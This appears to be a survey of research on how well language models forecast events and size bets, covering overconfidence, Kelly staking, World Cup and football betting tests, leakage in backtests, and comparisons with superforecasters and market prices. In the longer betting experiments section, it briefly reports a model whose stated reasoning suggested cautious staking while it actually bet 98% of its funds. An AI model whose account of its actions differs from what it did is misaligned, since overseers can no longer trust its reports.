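A model can meet this standard and still lose money if its forecasts are too optimistic. Suppose it gives a job a 75% chance of success when the true chance is 45%. Even with a cautious threshold of 70%, it accepts the job, which is consistent with its forecast. The forecast implies an average gain of 50 cents, but the model actually loses an average of 10 cents.

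However, the consistency test is fairly lenient. A model that accepts 95% of jobs regardless of its stated probability would be consistent with a threshold near zero 95% of the time. The models also gave the probability and the decision together, so they could have adjusted one to match the other.

The estimated risk aversion depends on taking the models' stated probabilities at face value. If a model succeeds on only half the jobs to which it gives a 70% chance of success, a 70% threshold for accepting jobs is exactly right for a risk-neutral model that corrects for its overconfidence. The prompt encouraged this correction by instructing models to decline jobs they weren't confident about and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. The apparent risk aversion may therefore come from models correcting their forecasts or simply following instructions.

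### Newer models predicting their own success

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 100 difficult software tasks. One copy of a model attempted each task, and another estimated the chance of success, either partway through or after reading the finished code.

| Model | Actual success | Estimate at 25% of the work | At 50% | At 75% | After finishing |
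|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

If these tasks had been $1 contracts, GPT-5.2-Codex's final estimate would have implied an average profit of 46 cents per contract, but accepting all of them would have lost an average of 30 cents each.

The estimates fell during the work, but by about as much when the work later succeeded as when it failed, so the drop was a poor predictor of failure. Asking the reviewing copy to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this lowered the estimates for good and bad code almost equally, and Platt scaling corrected the estimates better. On an easier set of software tasks, Barkan and colleagues had instead found that Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their study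 also differed in asking the working model itself for the estimates.

More recent models are still overconfident before they start a task. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models read a description of a command-line task and estimated their chance of completing it. GLM-5.2's average estimate was 13 percentage points too high, and that of the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B was 38 points too high. On a harder set of tasks, the gaps were 15 and 41 points. The models lowered their estimates for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell.

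### The Kelly rule

The programming contracts had fixed stakes. When a bettor can choose the stake, the engineer John Kelly's rule from 1956 gives the share of funds that makes them grow fastest in the long run. If a bet wins with probability p and pays a profit of b for each unit staked, the share is

f = p − (1 − p)/b.

For a 55% chance at even money, b is 1 and the stake is 0.55 − 0.45, or 10% of funds. The table compares this stake with others for the same bet. Long-run growth is the typical percentage change in funds per bet over many repeated bets.

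| Stake | Average profit per bet, as a share of funds | Long-run growth per bet |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.50% |
| 20% | 2% | −0.01% |
| 40% | 4% | −4.4% |

Larger stakes raise the average profit, but more of it comes from a few very lucky sequences. A risk-neutral bettor would stake everything. The Kelly bettor maximises the expected logarithm of its funds, and this logarithmic utility makes it risk-averse.

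The rule assumes that p is correct. A bettor who mistakes a 55% chance of winning for 65% will stake 30%, and its funds will shrink by about 1.6% per bet even though the bet is favourable. The horse-racing gambler Bill Benter therefore staked only a fraction of the Kelly amount, as Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) recount in *KellyBench*. Staking half the Kelly amount still gives about three quarters of the growth when p is right.

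### Four assistants at the World Cup

In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Claude Opus 4.8, ChatGPT (GPT-5.5), Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok used web search to forecast all 104 matches, each about 24 hours before kick-off. They gave probabilities for a win by either team and for a draw after 90 minutes. They could also bet on one of these results at bookmakers' odds, choosing a stake of up to $100 in virtual money.

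| Forecaster | Brier score | Correct top picks | Bets | Average stake | Net result | Return on stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.471 | 66.4% | 73 | $21 | −$275 | −18.1% |
| ChatGPT | 0.473 | 68.3% | 55 | $27 | +$118 | +8.0% |
| Gemini | 0.483 | 65.4% | 103 | $84 | +$322 | +3.7% |
| Grok | 0.471 | 68.3% | 104 | $61 | +$650 | +10.3% |
| Betting market (flat $100 on each favourite) | 0.469 | 68.3% | 104 | $100 | +$1,041 | +10.0% |

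The Brier score here adds up the squared errors for all three results, so giving each a probability of one third would score 0.667. All four assistants had the same top pick in 92% of matches. None beat the market's Brier score, but Claude and Grok were only 0.002 behind, and both had slightly better log scores. In the study's figures, Gemini was ahead of the market in the group stage and the other three were ahead of it in the knockout rounds, although the study reports that the market led in each phase.

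All four models were underconfident about their top picks, which won more often than the models predicted. Expected calibration error ranged from 0.068 for Gemini to 0.116 for Claude. But favourites did unusually well in this tournament. Those with about a 62% chance according to the odds won 78% of the time, so any forecaster that stayed close to the odds would have looked underconfident.

*AI World Cup 2026* (Shianifar and Faiud, 2026) covered the same tournament in a different format and gave a different impression. Ten assistants predicted the score of every group match before the first kick-off and gave one confidence figure for each prediction. Each assistant's average confidence exceeded the percentage of results it got right, by 0.2 to 14 percentage points. It is unclear whether the assistants meant confidence in the exact score or only in the result. If they meant the exact score,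 they were far more overconfident, since none got more than 14% of scores right.

### What the stakes reveal

If q is the break-even probability implied by the odds, the Kelly stake can also be written as

f = (p − q)/(1 − q).

A bettor who gives a team a 64% chance when the odds imply 60% should stake 10% of their funds. If the $100 limit is treated as the whole fund, Gemini's average stake of $84 at those odds would be justified only if it gave the team about a 94% chance. Its probabilities were much closer to the market's than that.

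The comparison is not quite fair to Gemini, because each match had its own $100 limit, regardless of earlier losses. A risk-neutral bettor should then stake the full $100 on every bet it considers favourable and nothing on the rest. Gemini's large stakes fit that rule, but betting on 103 of 104 matches fits it only if Gemini estimated that almost every match offered favourable odds.

Grok's stakes rose with its confidence (a correlation of 0.85), which the study describes as similar to Kelly's rule. But the Kelly stake depends on how far the bettor's probability exceeds the one implied by the odds. If the bettor's probability is 80% and the odds also imply 80%, the Kelly stake is zero. The correlation between Grok's stakes and this difference in probability was only 0.13.

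Claude bet against the market's favourite 58% of the time and tended to stake slightly more when it was less confident. A taste for risk could explain this, but so could Kelly's rule, because an outcome with a 30% chance is worth backing at odds that imply 25%, even though it will probably lose. Claude's stakes were also the smallest on average. Its losses could therefore come from inaccurate probabilities or bad luck, without any unusual attitude to risk.

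### How little one tournament proves

A flat bet on every favourite returned 10.0%. Assuming the same odds for every bet, the standard error of this return is about 7 percentage points, so a strategy with no advantage could easily have produced it. The same rough calculation gives standard errors of about 14 points for Claude's return and 8 for Grok's. Both are probably too small, because the calculation ignores differences in stakes and odds.

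Grok had the best return on bets against the favourite, 33%, but it made only five such bets. The reported range of success rates means that two of them won. If the stakes and odds were the same for every bet, winning one instead of two would have turned the 33% gain into a 33% loss. The study concludes that betting against the market was unprofitable for all four assistants, but its own figure for Grok contradicts this.

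*LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) covered the same 104 matches but ranked the models differently. It tested seven models, including the same versions of Claude and Gemini as the four-assistant study. Gemini had the best Brier score and Claude the second worst, whereas in the four-assistant study Claude had the best and Gemini the worst. None of the 21 differences between pairs of the seven models was statistically significant. Schröder and colleagues also found no consistent bias in calibration.

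*WorldCup Arena* (Wang, Bian et al., 2026) awarded points for seven kinds of prediction per match. Claude came first of six models, but it kept first place in only 54% of simulated tournaments that resampled the matches. Three different models came first across five ways of adding up the same predictions.

### Longer betting experiments

Grady and colleagues tested five language models over the full 2023–24 season of English football. Each started with the equivalent of £100,000 and had to build a statistical model, compare its predictions with the bookmakers' odds and choose stakes. Losses carried over, so Kelly's reasoning about stake sizes applied in full. The language models could have known some results from training, but they were instructed to follow systematic rules rather than rely on that knowledge.

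All five models lost money on average over five runs each, from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 89.6% for Kimi K2.5. In six of the 25 runs, the model lost everything. On the bets they placed, the models' probabilities had worse log scores than the market's, so better bet sizes alone would probably not have made them profitable.

Badly sized bets added to the losses. Nearly all the models discussed Kelly's rule, but in seven runs a model wrote code for it and never used the code when betting. One Kimi run had a correct function for staking a quarter of the Kelly amount, yet accidentally bet 98% of its remaining funds on a single match. A researcher who read only the model's reasoning would have thought it bet much more cautiously than it did.

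Profit is noisy even over a whole season. GPT-5.4's five runs on the same matches ranged from a 33% loss to a 34% gain. When Grady and colleagues resampled Claude Opus 4.6's daily results, about a third of the simulated seasons were profitable, although the model lost 11% on average. A human analyst earned 5.1% from 39 bets, but the analyst's own probabilities implied a 38% chance that those bets would lose money overall.

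Results with real money also depend on where the model trades. In *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), six models each traded $10,000 on Kalshi for 57 days and lost between 16.0% and 30.8%. The same models lost an average of 1.1% on Polymarket, where they traded for about half as long and could search for markets themselves.

Profit can also diverge from accuracy for reasons other than luck. Gu and colleagues give the example of an event with a true chance of 60%, a market price of 50 cents per $1 contract and a forecaster who says 90%. The market is off by 10 points and the forecaster by 30, but buying a contract still earns 10 cents on average, because the forecaster is right that the price is too low. If the forecaster used the Kelly rule to size bets, however, they would stake 80% of their funds each time, and those funds would shrink by about 25% per bet in the long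 run.

Gu and colleagues compared staking rules on 94,453 forecasts by 18 models, assuming that the trades didn't move prices. With stakes proportional to the gap between forecast and price, Claude Fable 5 returned 29% and GPT-5.6 Sol 27%. One version of GPT-5.5 returned 17%, even though its Brier score was slightly worse than the market's. Based on the reported differences between the rules, four of five leading entries, including Claude Fable 5 and this version of GPT-5.5, would have lost practically everything with full Kelly staking. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Sol, would have gained about 1,250%, with a confidence interval that extends to a loss of about 96%.

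## What shows forecasting skill

A forecaster has skill if its probabilities for unresolved questions are more accurate than base rates or a public market price. Repeatability, coherence, low optimism and risk neutrality don't guarantee this:

- A model that answers 30% to every question is perfectly repeatable.
- A model that gives a 95% chance of a hurricane in London tomorrow, and a 5% chance of none, is coherent.
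- A model that gives every new drug the average success rate has no optimistic lean, but it can't tell good drugs from bad ones.
- A model that always takes the bet with the higher expected value is risk-neutral, but it will lose money if its probabilities are wrong.

A convincing test of skill uses questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so the model can't rely on memory. The baseline must also be fair. For example, a model that forecasts the day before an election has an advantage over people who forecast a month earlier. Where a public price exists, the forecaster should also know something the price doesn't already reflect. The test needs enough independent questions to make luck an unlikely explanation.

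Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) illustrates the problem of luck. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. On the day before the election, their Brier score for 16 races was 0.086, compared with 0.101 for Polymarket, assuming the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. Iowa accounts for about 40% of this lead, because the superforecasters gave the winner a 52% chance and Polymarket gave 43%. They also gave the Democrats who won Ohio and Michigan higher chances than Polymarket did, so a single national swing could have produced much of their lead.

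A forecaster can also score well by gambling when many questions depend on the same event. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe a forecaster that treats one side's victory in an election with even odds as certain and adjusts all its other political forecasts to match. That side will win half the time, and the forecaster will then beat every calibrated forecaster on all of these questions.

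### Leakage in tests on past events

Outcomes can take years to be known, so many researchers use backtests, in which they ask a model about past events as if they were still in the future. Information about the outcome can then reach the model in several ways.

Sometimes a model can work out the answer from the question itself. In 2021, it was reasonable to ask whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model given the same question in a 2025 backtest can deduce that the answer is "no", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026 and the researcher already knows the outcome. Paleka and colleagues found that the timing of the test revealed the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one existing data set and at least 10% in another. Questions written from later news stories have a related problem, since news mostly covers things that happened. On one such set, even simple classifiers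 answered more than 80% of the questions correctly.

Search engines can also return later material despite a date limit. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned a misdated page about the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. It also ranked an older article about the Electoral College highly, although few people connected that date with US politics before 2021. A filter can remove the misdated page, but it would miss the older article, because only the article's ranking, not its text, reveals what happened later.

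The third route is the model's memory. Developers publish a training cutoff, the date at which a model's training data end, but the data may include some later information. GPT-4o normally answered that it had no information about events after October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month. The answer may have been a guess, because the press had already discussed a visit.

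Telling a model to ignore outcomes it knows doesn't remove their effect on its forecasts. The review of forecasting tournaments by Metaculus (2026) cites a study in which a 52% gap in Brier scores remained between models told to ignore the outcomes and models that didn't know them. The review also describes a system that narrowly beat a human crowd on 177 past questions, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against 0.0952. However, the system won only after its forecasts were recalibrated and the crowd's were not, and the result did not hold on another set of questions.

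### Measuring how much leakage inflates a score

The usual check for leakage compares a model's accuracy before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, showed that models with no leakage can fail this check. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, and four did significantly better on the earlier questions. A model legitimately knows more about the period near its cutoff, and this knowledge gradually goes out of date.

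Testing a model on more events from before its training cutoff doesn't show how much of its score comes from leakage. Suppose a model has a Brier score of 0.15 on such events. Zhang and Stadie proved that, without further assumptions, its score without leakage could be anywhere from 0.15 to 1. Their method therefore adds outside information in one of two ways.

One way to detect leakage is to check for a sudden rise in error at a reliable cutoff date. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, but memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff, so a sudden rise there indicates leakage. Another way is to compare the model with one that could not have seen any of the outcomes. Suppose the first model's Brier score worsens from 0.15 before its cutoff to 0.20 after it, while the comparison model's worsens from 0.18 to 0.21 on the same questions. Then 0.03 of the first model's change comes from older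 knowledge or harder questions, the remaining 0.02 is leakage, and its adjusted pre-cutoff score is 0.17. This assumes that both models' accuracy would have changed equally without leakage. A comparison model too weak to benefit from recent knowledge would make the leakage look larger than it is.

Even a vague memory of an outcome can greatly improve a model's score. Suppose a model would have given an event a 40% chance without any memory of the outcome, but a partial memory that it happened moves the forecast halfway to 100%, to 70%. The squared error falls by three quarters, from 0.36 to 0.09. If the forecast without memory had been 95%, even a perfect memory would have reduced the error by only 0.0025. Leakage therefore improves scores most when outcomes are surprising, and the share of questions a model remembers is a poor measure of how much its score has improved.

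Zhang and Stadie tested the method by planting leakage in one of two otherwise matched models. The method detected the leakage, tracked its amount and found none in the clean model. Among leading models, it found one clear sign of leakage at a cutoff. Five other models had done better on older questions, but the method found no significant leakage at the cutoffs tested. It could have missed small amounts.

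### The cancer-trial audit

Fezzi's audit of cancer-trial forecasts shows how much apparent skill can depend on leakage. Its main set contained 675 phase 3 trials, which are large, late-stage tests of treatments. All started after 2015, and 75.4% ran to completion. The prompts described each trial's design but left out its title and registry number.

The enrollment number in the description partly revealed whether a trial had been completed. Once a trial has ended, the registry gives the number of patients who actually enrolled, which is usually lower if the trial stopped early. The median was 96 for stopped trials and 296 for completed ones. A standard statistical model using this number and other design features had an AUC (the chance of ranking a completed trial above a stopped one) of 72%, which fell to 56% without the number. The language models' AUC fell by only two to five percentage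 points, so most of their apparent skill did not come from the enrollment number.

Much of the models' apparent forecasting skill could have come from memory. From the designs alone, the models supplied some correct registry numbers, which lucky guesses can't explain because the numbers have eight digits. When the models claimed to remember an outcome, they were right 72% to 87% of the time. In another test, Fezzi gave them only the registry number and title, and their AUCs were within 1.6 points of those they achieved with the design.

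| Model | Average forecast of completion | Trials identified exactly | AUC, main set | AUC, later trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.8% | 69% | 90% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 63% | 84% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 69.4% | 43% | 83% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 67.3% | 46% | 72% | 57% |

The AUCs in the table exclude the enrolment number, while the average forecasts include it. Incorrect recall may help explain why every average forecast is below the true completion rate. Of the trials that Claude recalled as stopped, 30% had run to completion, and for DeepSeek the figure was 53%.

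Over six runs on 150 trials, Claude's AUC ranged from 92.8% to 94.5%, and DeepSeek's from 72.3% to 79.8%. DeepSeek's AUC varies enough between runs that a single run is a poor basis for comparing it with another model.

The later trials in the table are 136 trials whose status became final after GPT-5.5's cutoff of 1 December 2025. All four models did much worse on them, and only Claude and GPT-5.5 were clearly better than chance. The models may have done worse partly because they could not recall these outcomes from training, but the later trials may also have been harder to predict.

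Claude's cutoff was six months later than GPT-5.5's, and Fezzi used this gap to test whether memory explained Claude's lead. Only Claude could have seen the outcomes of the 93 trials that became final between the two cutoffs, but its AUC on them was just one point higher. On the 43 trials that became final after both cutoffs, its lead was 24 points. If memory explained the lead, it would have been larger on the first group. The 24-point lead is imprecise because only nine of those 43 trials stopped early, but the comparison is still evidence that Claude's advantage isn't mainly recall.

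Recall seems to have raised Claude's score in the main set, where its AUC was 92% for the trials it identified and 85% for the others. DeepSeek's AUC was about the same for both groups. The audit is therefore evidence of modest real skill, at least for Claude, but Claude's 16-point lead over the statistical model on the later trials was not quite statistically significant. The forecasts were about whether trials would be completed, not whether drugs work. Poor efficacy or futility was the stated reason for only 16% of the stopped trials in the full data set.

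### Bots against professional forecasters

Live tournaments largely avoid these problems because entrants answer before the outcome is known. In the Metaculus Cup, people and automated forecasters ("bots") answer the same questions. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a bot was in first place on 20 August 2026 and bots held five of the top ten places. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that AI systems finished first and second in September and that none had won before. But in a contest with hundreds of entrants, the winner is usually lucky as well as skilled.

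Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes a better-controlled comparison. Each season, professional forecasters answer some of the questions in a Metaculus bot tournament. In the spring 2026 round, Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. It chose a team of the ten best bots using questions the professionals had not answered, then compared that team with the professional team on 99 questions both had answered. A bot that was lucky during selection would therefore have no advantage in the comparison.

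On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities the two teams gave the actual outcome. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did, such as 41% instead of 50%.

| Season | Bot team's average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
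| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. The p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the true difference between the teams could be around six points in either direction.

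Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Adding weaker bots to the bot team lowered its score, and all 274 bots combined scored −12.08 against the professionals.

### ForecastBench and its 2024 human baseline

The other main comparison is ForecastBench, a continuously updated set of questions about future events. Half are "dataset" questions, which software generates from sources such as stock prices and economic statistics. The rest are "market" questions from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. ForecastBench's score, the Brier Index, runs from 0% to 100%. A perfect score is 100%, and an uninformed guess scores 50%, according to the research organisation Epoch AI.

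In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in overall accuracy. The p-value for the difference was 0.41 for the best system, from Cassi AI, and 0.14 to 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI superiority.

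Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts come from a single round in July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and made few updates, although research has found that teams do better. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the Forecasting Research Institute accepts part of the criticism. The institute adjusts scores for the difficulty of different question sets and acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

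This objection largely does not apply to FutureEval, because its professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same season. In its July reply, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's statement that professionals led "by a large margin", but that statement described the seasons up to mid-2025. By spring 2026, the professionals' lead was 1.25 points and no longer statistically significant.

The old baseline also makes published scores misleading over time. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, recalculated the market scores from ForecastBench's published files. If A is a forecaster's Brier score minus the market's on the same questions, and C is the market's average Brier score over all questions, then

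Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(A + C)).

For the superforecasters, A is −0.0173. C was about 0.056 in April 2026 and 0.077 in August, which gives indexes of 80.3 and 75.6, both matching the published scores. Their index therefore fell by 4.7 points even though their forecasts had not changed.

### What copying a price can earn

For each market question, ForecastBench supplies the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due, and a model can simply repeat it. Over 3,175 resolved questions, these prices had a Brier score of 0.084, while always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. Copying the prices would therefore have cut the error by two thirds without any forecasting.

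Copying the market price would score about 70.9 on the Brier Index. ForecastBench's own baseline models had a median score of 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so most of their apparent skill on market questions came from the price. They would have scored higher by copying it exactly.

Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. Dominus found correlations above 0.99 in only nine of 531 sets of forecasts, and above 0.95 in 77. A high correlation doesn't prove that a model copied the prices, because accurate independent forecasters also tend to agree. About half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little room for disagreement.

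Dominus also compares 527 entries with the price on the day the forecasts were due, but describes it as the price in their prompts, which was ten days older and less accurate. Of these entries, 442 did significantly worse than the newer price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. On the public leaderboard, 34 of 273 entries scored better than the newer price, while 69, about a quarter, scored better than the price in the prompt, although some of these 69 leads may be luck. The newer price is still a useful standard for systems that can search the web, since they may be able to look it up.

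With hundreds of entries tested, some could appear significantly better than the newer price by chance. Ninety of the 527 entries were not clearly worse than that price, and if none of the 90 had a real advantage, about two would still appear significantly better. Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median forecast (p = 0.017) were the only two that did.

Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi's system need no correction because other people had already singled them out. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human baseline from the start. But the Forecasting Research Institute singled out Cassi's system because it was at the top of the leaderboard, largely on the same questions. Selection may therefore still have inflated its result, and only its score on later questions can show by how much.

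The same caution applies to stories of trading profits. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) recounts meeting a company founder who said that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Such a result is hard to interpret without knowing how many similar systems lost money.

### Testing for added information

A forecast that is less accurate than the market can still be useful if it contains information the price lacks. Suppose 200 questions all have a market price of 60%, and the event happens in 70 of the 100 questions in group A and 50 of the 100 in group B. The last column shows how much each forecaster's probabilities would improve predictions that already use the price.

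| Forecaster | Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Brier score | Added information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the price | 60% | 60% | 0.24 | 0 |
| Adjusts the price at random | 50% or 70% | 50% or 70% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Recognises the two groups | 70% | 50% | 0.23 | 0.021 |
| Recognises them but is too confident | 90% | 70% | 0.27 | 0.021 |

The last forecaster has the worst Brier score but adds as much information as the third. A user could combine its forecasts with the price and correct its overconfidence. The copier adds no information, even though its Brier score is better.

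To measure this, a researcher fits one statistical model that predicts outcomes from the price alone and another that uses both the price and the forecast. The added information is the improvement in the average logarithm of the probability given to what happened:

added information = [log-likelihood(price and forecast) − log-likelihood(price)] / N.

The unit is the nat, meaning that the logarithms are natural. A gain of 0.09 nats raises the typical probability given to the actual outcome by about 9%. Even a useless forecast improves the fit by chance, by about 1/(2N) nats on average, where N is the number of questions. This is 0.018 nats with 28 questions and 0.002 with 250, so comparisons between forecasters who answered different numbers of questions need a correction.

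Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, applied the test to about 371,000 model forecasts from 25 ForecastBench rounds. After the correction, the models added about 0.001 nats on average and did not improve between 2024 and 2026. Superforecasters added about 0.09 nats in the July 2024 round. On the 56 market questions they answered, superforecasters added 0.084 nats and the models added −0.003. The size of this difference is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.177.

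On the superforecasters' questions, Vaticinus Research reports a Brier score of 0.131 for the market and Dominus reports 0.100, probably because Vaticinus Research used the price supplied with the questions and Dominus used the newer one. The superforecasters' median forecast beat the market in both analyses, scoring 0.087 in one and 0.083 in the other.

Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems itself, mainly tested standard models with fixed prompts. Outside teams' systems, which can do their own research, added 0.004 nats on average, but this fell to almost zero without their best round. The study therefore gives good evidence that standard models add little beyond the price, but it doesn't show whether the best specialised systems add more.

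A small *Financial Times* test provides similar evidence. According to Good Judgment, an AI system matched the market in a backtest on US interest-rate decisions, and its explanations cited market-based trackers as a main source. The Federal Reserve makes about eight such decisions a year, so a test starting in November 2024 covers too few outcomes to detect a modest advantage.

### Questions where skill is unproven

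Most live tests ask about events within a few weeks or months. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, discusses several harder kinds of question, including conditional ones, such as how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win the next election. In tests about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Alexander thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. Testing this skill is slow because an answer can be scored only if the condition comes true. If each condition has a 20% chance, 100 questions will produce only about 20 usable results.

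Causal questions are harder still. A crash may be more likely after a Democratic victory because a weak economy helped the Democrats win, rather than because their policies caused it. Researchers at the institute are studying this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one decision and observe the results. It is unclear how well skill in the game would carry over to predicting the effects of real policies.

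Forecasts of AI progress have also been poor. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, and AI then solved one. One such miss is weak evidence, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, but Alexander cites a long list of forecasts that underestimated AI in the same way.

Long-range skill is largely untested. ForecastBench includes questions that look up to ten years ahead, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, but its first round was in 2024. Early results can mislead, because a question about whether something will happen by 2034 can usually resolve early only if the answer is "yes". Suppose 30 of 100 such events will eventually happen, ten of them in the first two years. On those ten questions, a forecaster who correctly gave every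 event a 30% chance would have a Brier score of 0.49, while one who gave every event 90% would score 0.01 (lower is better).
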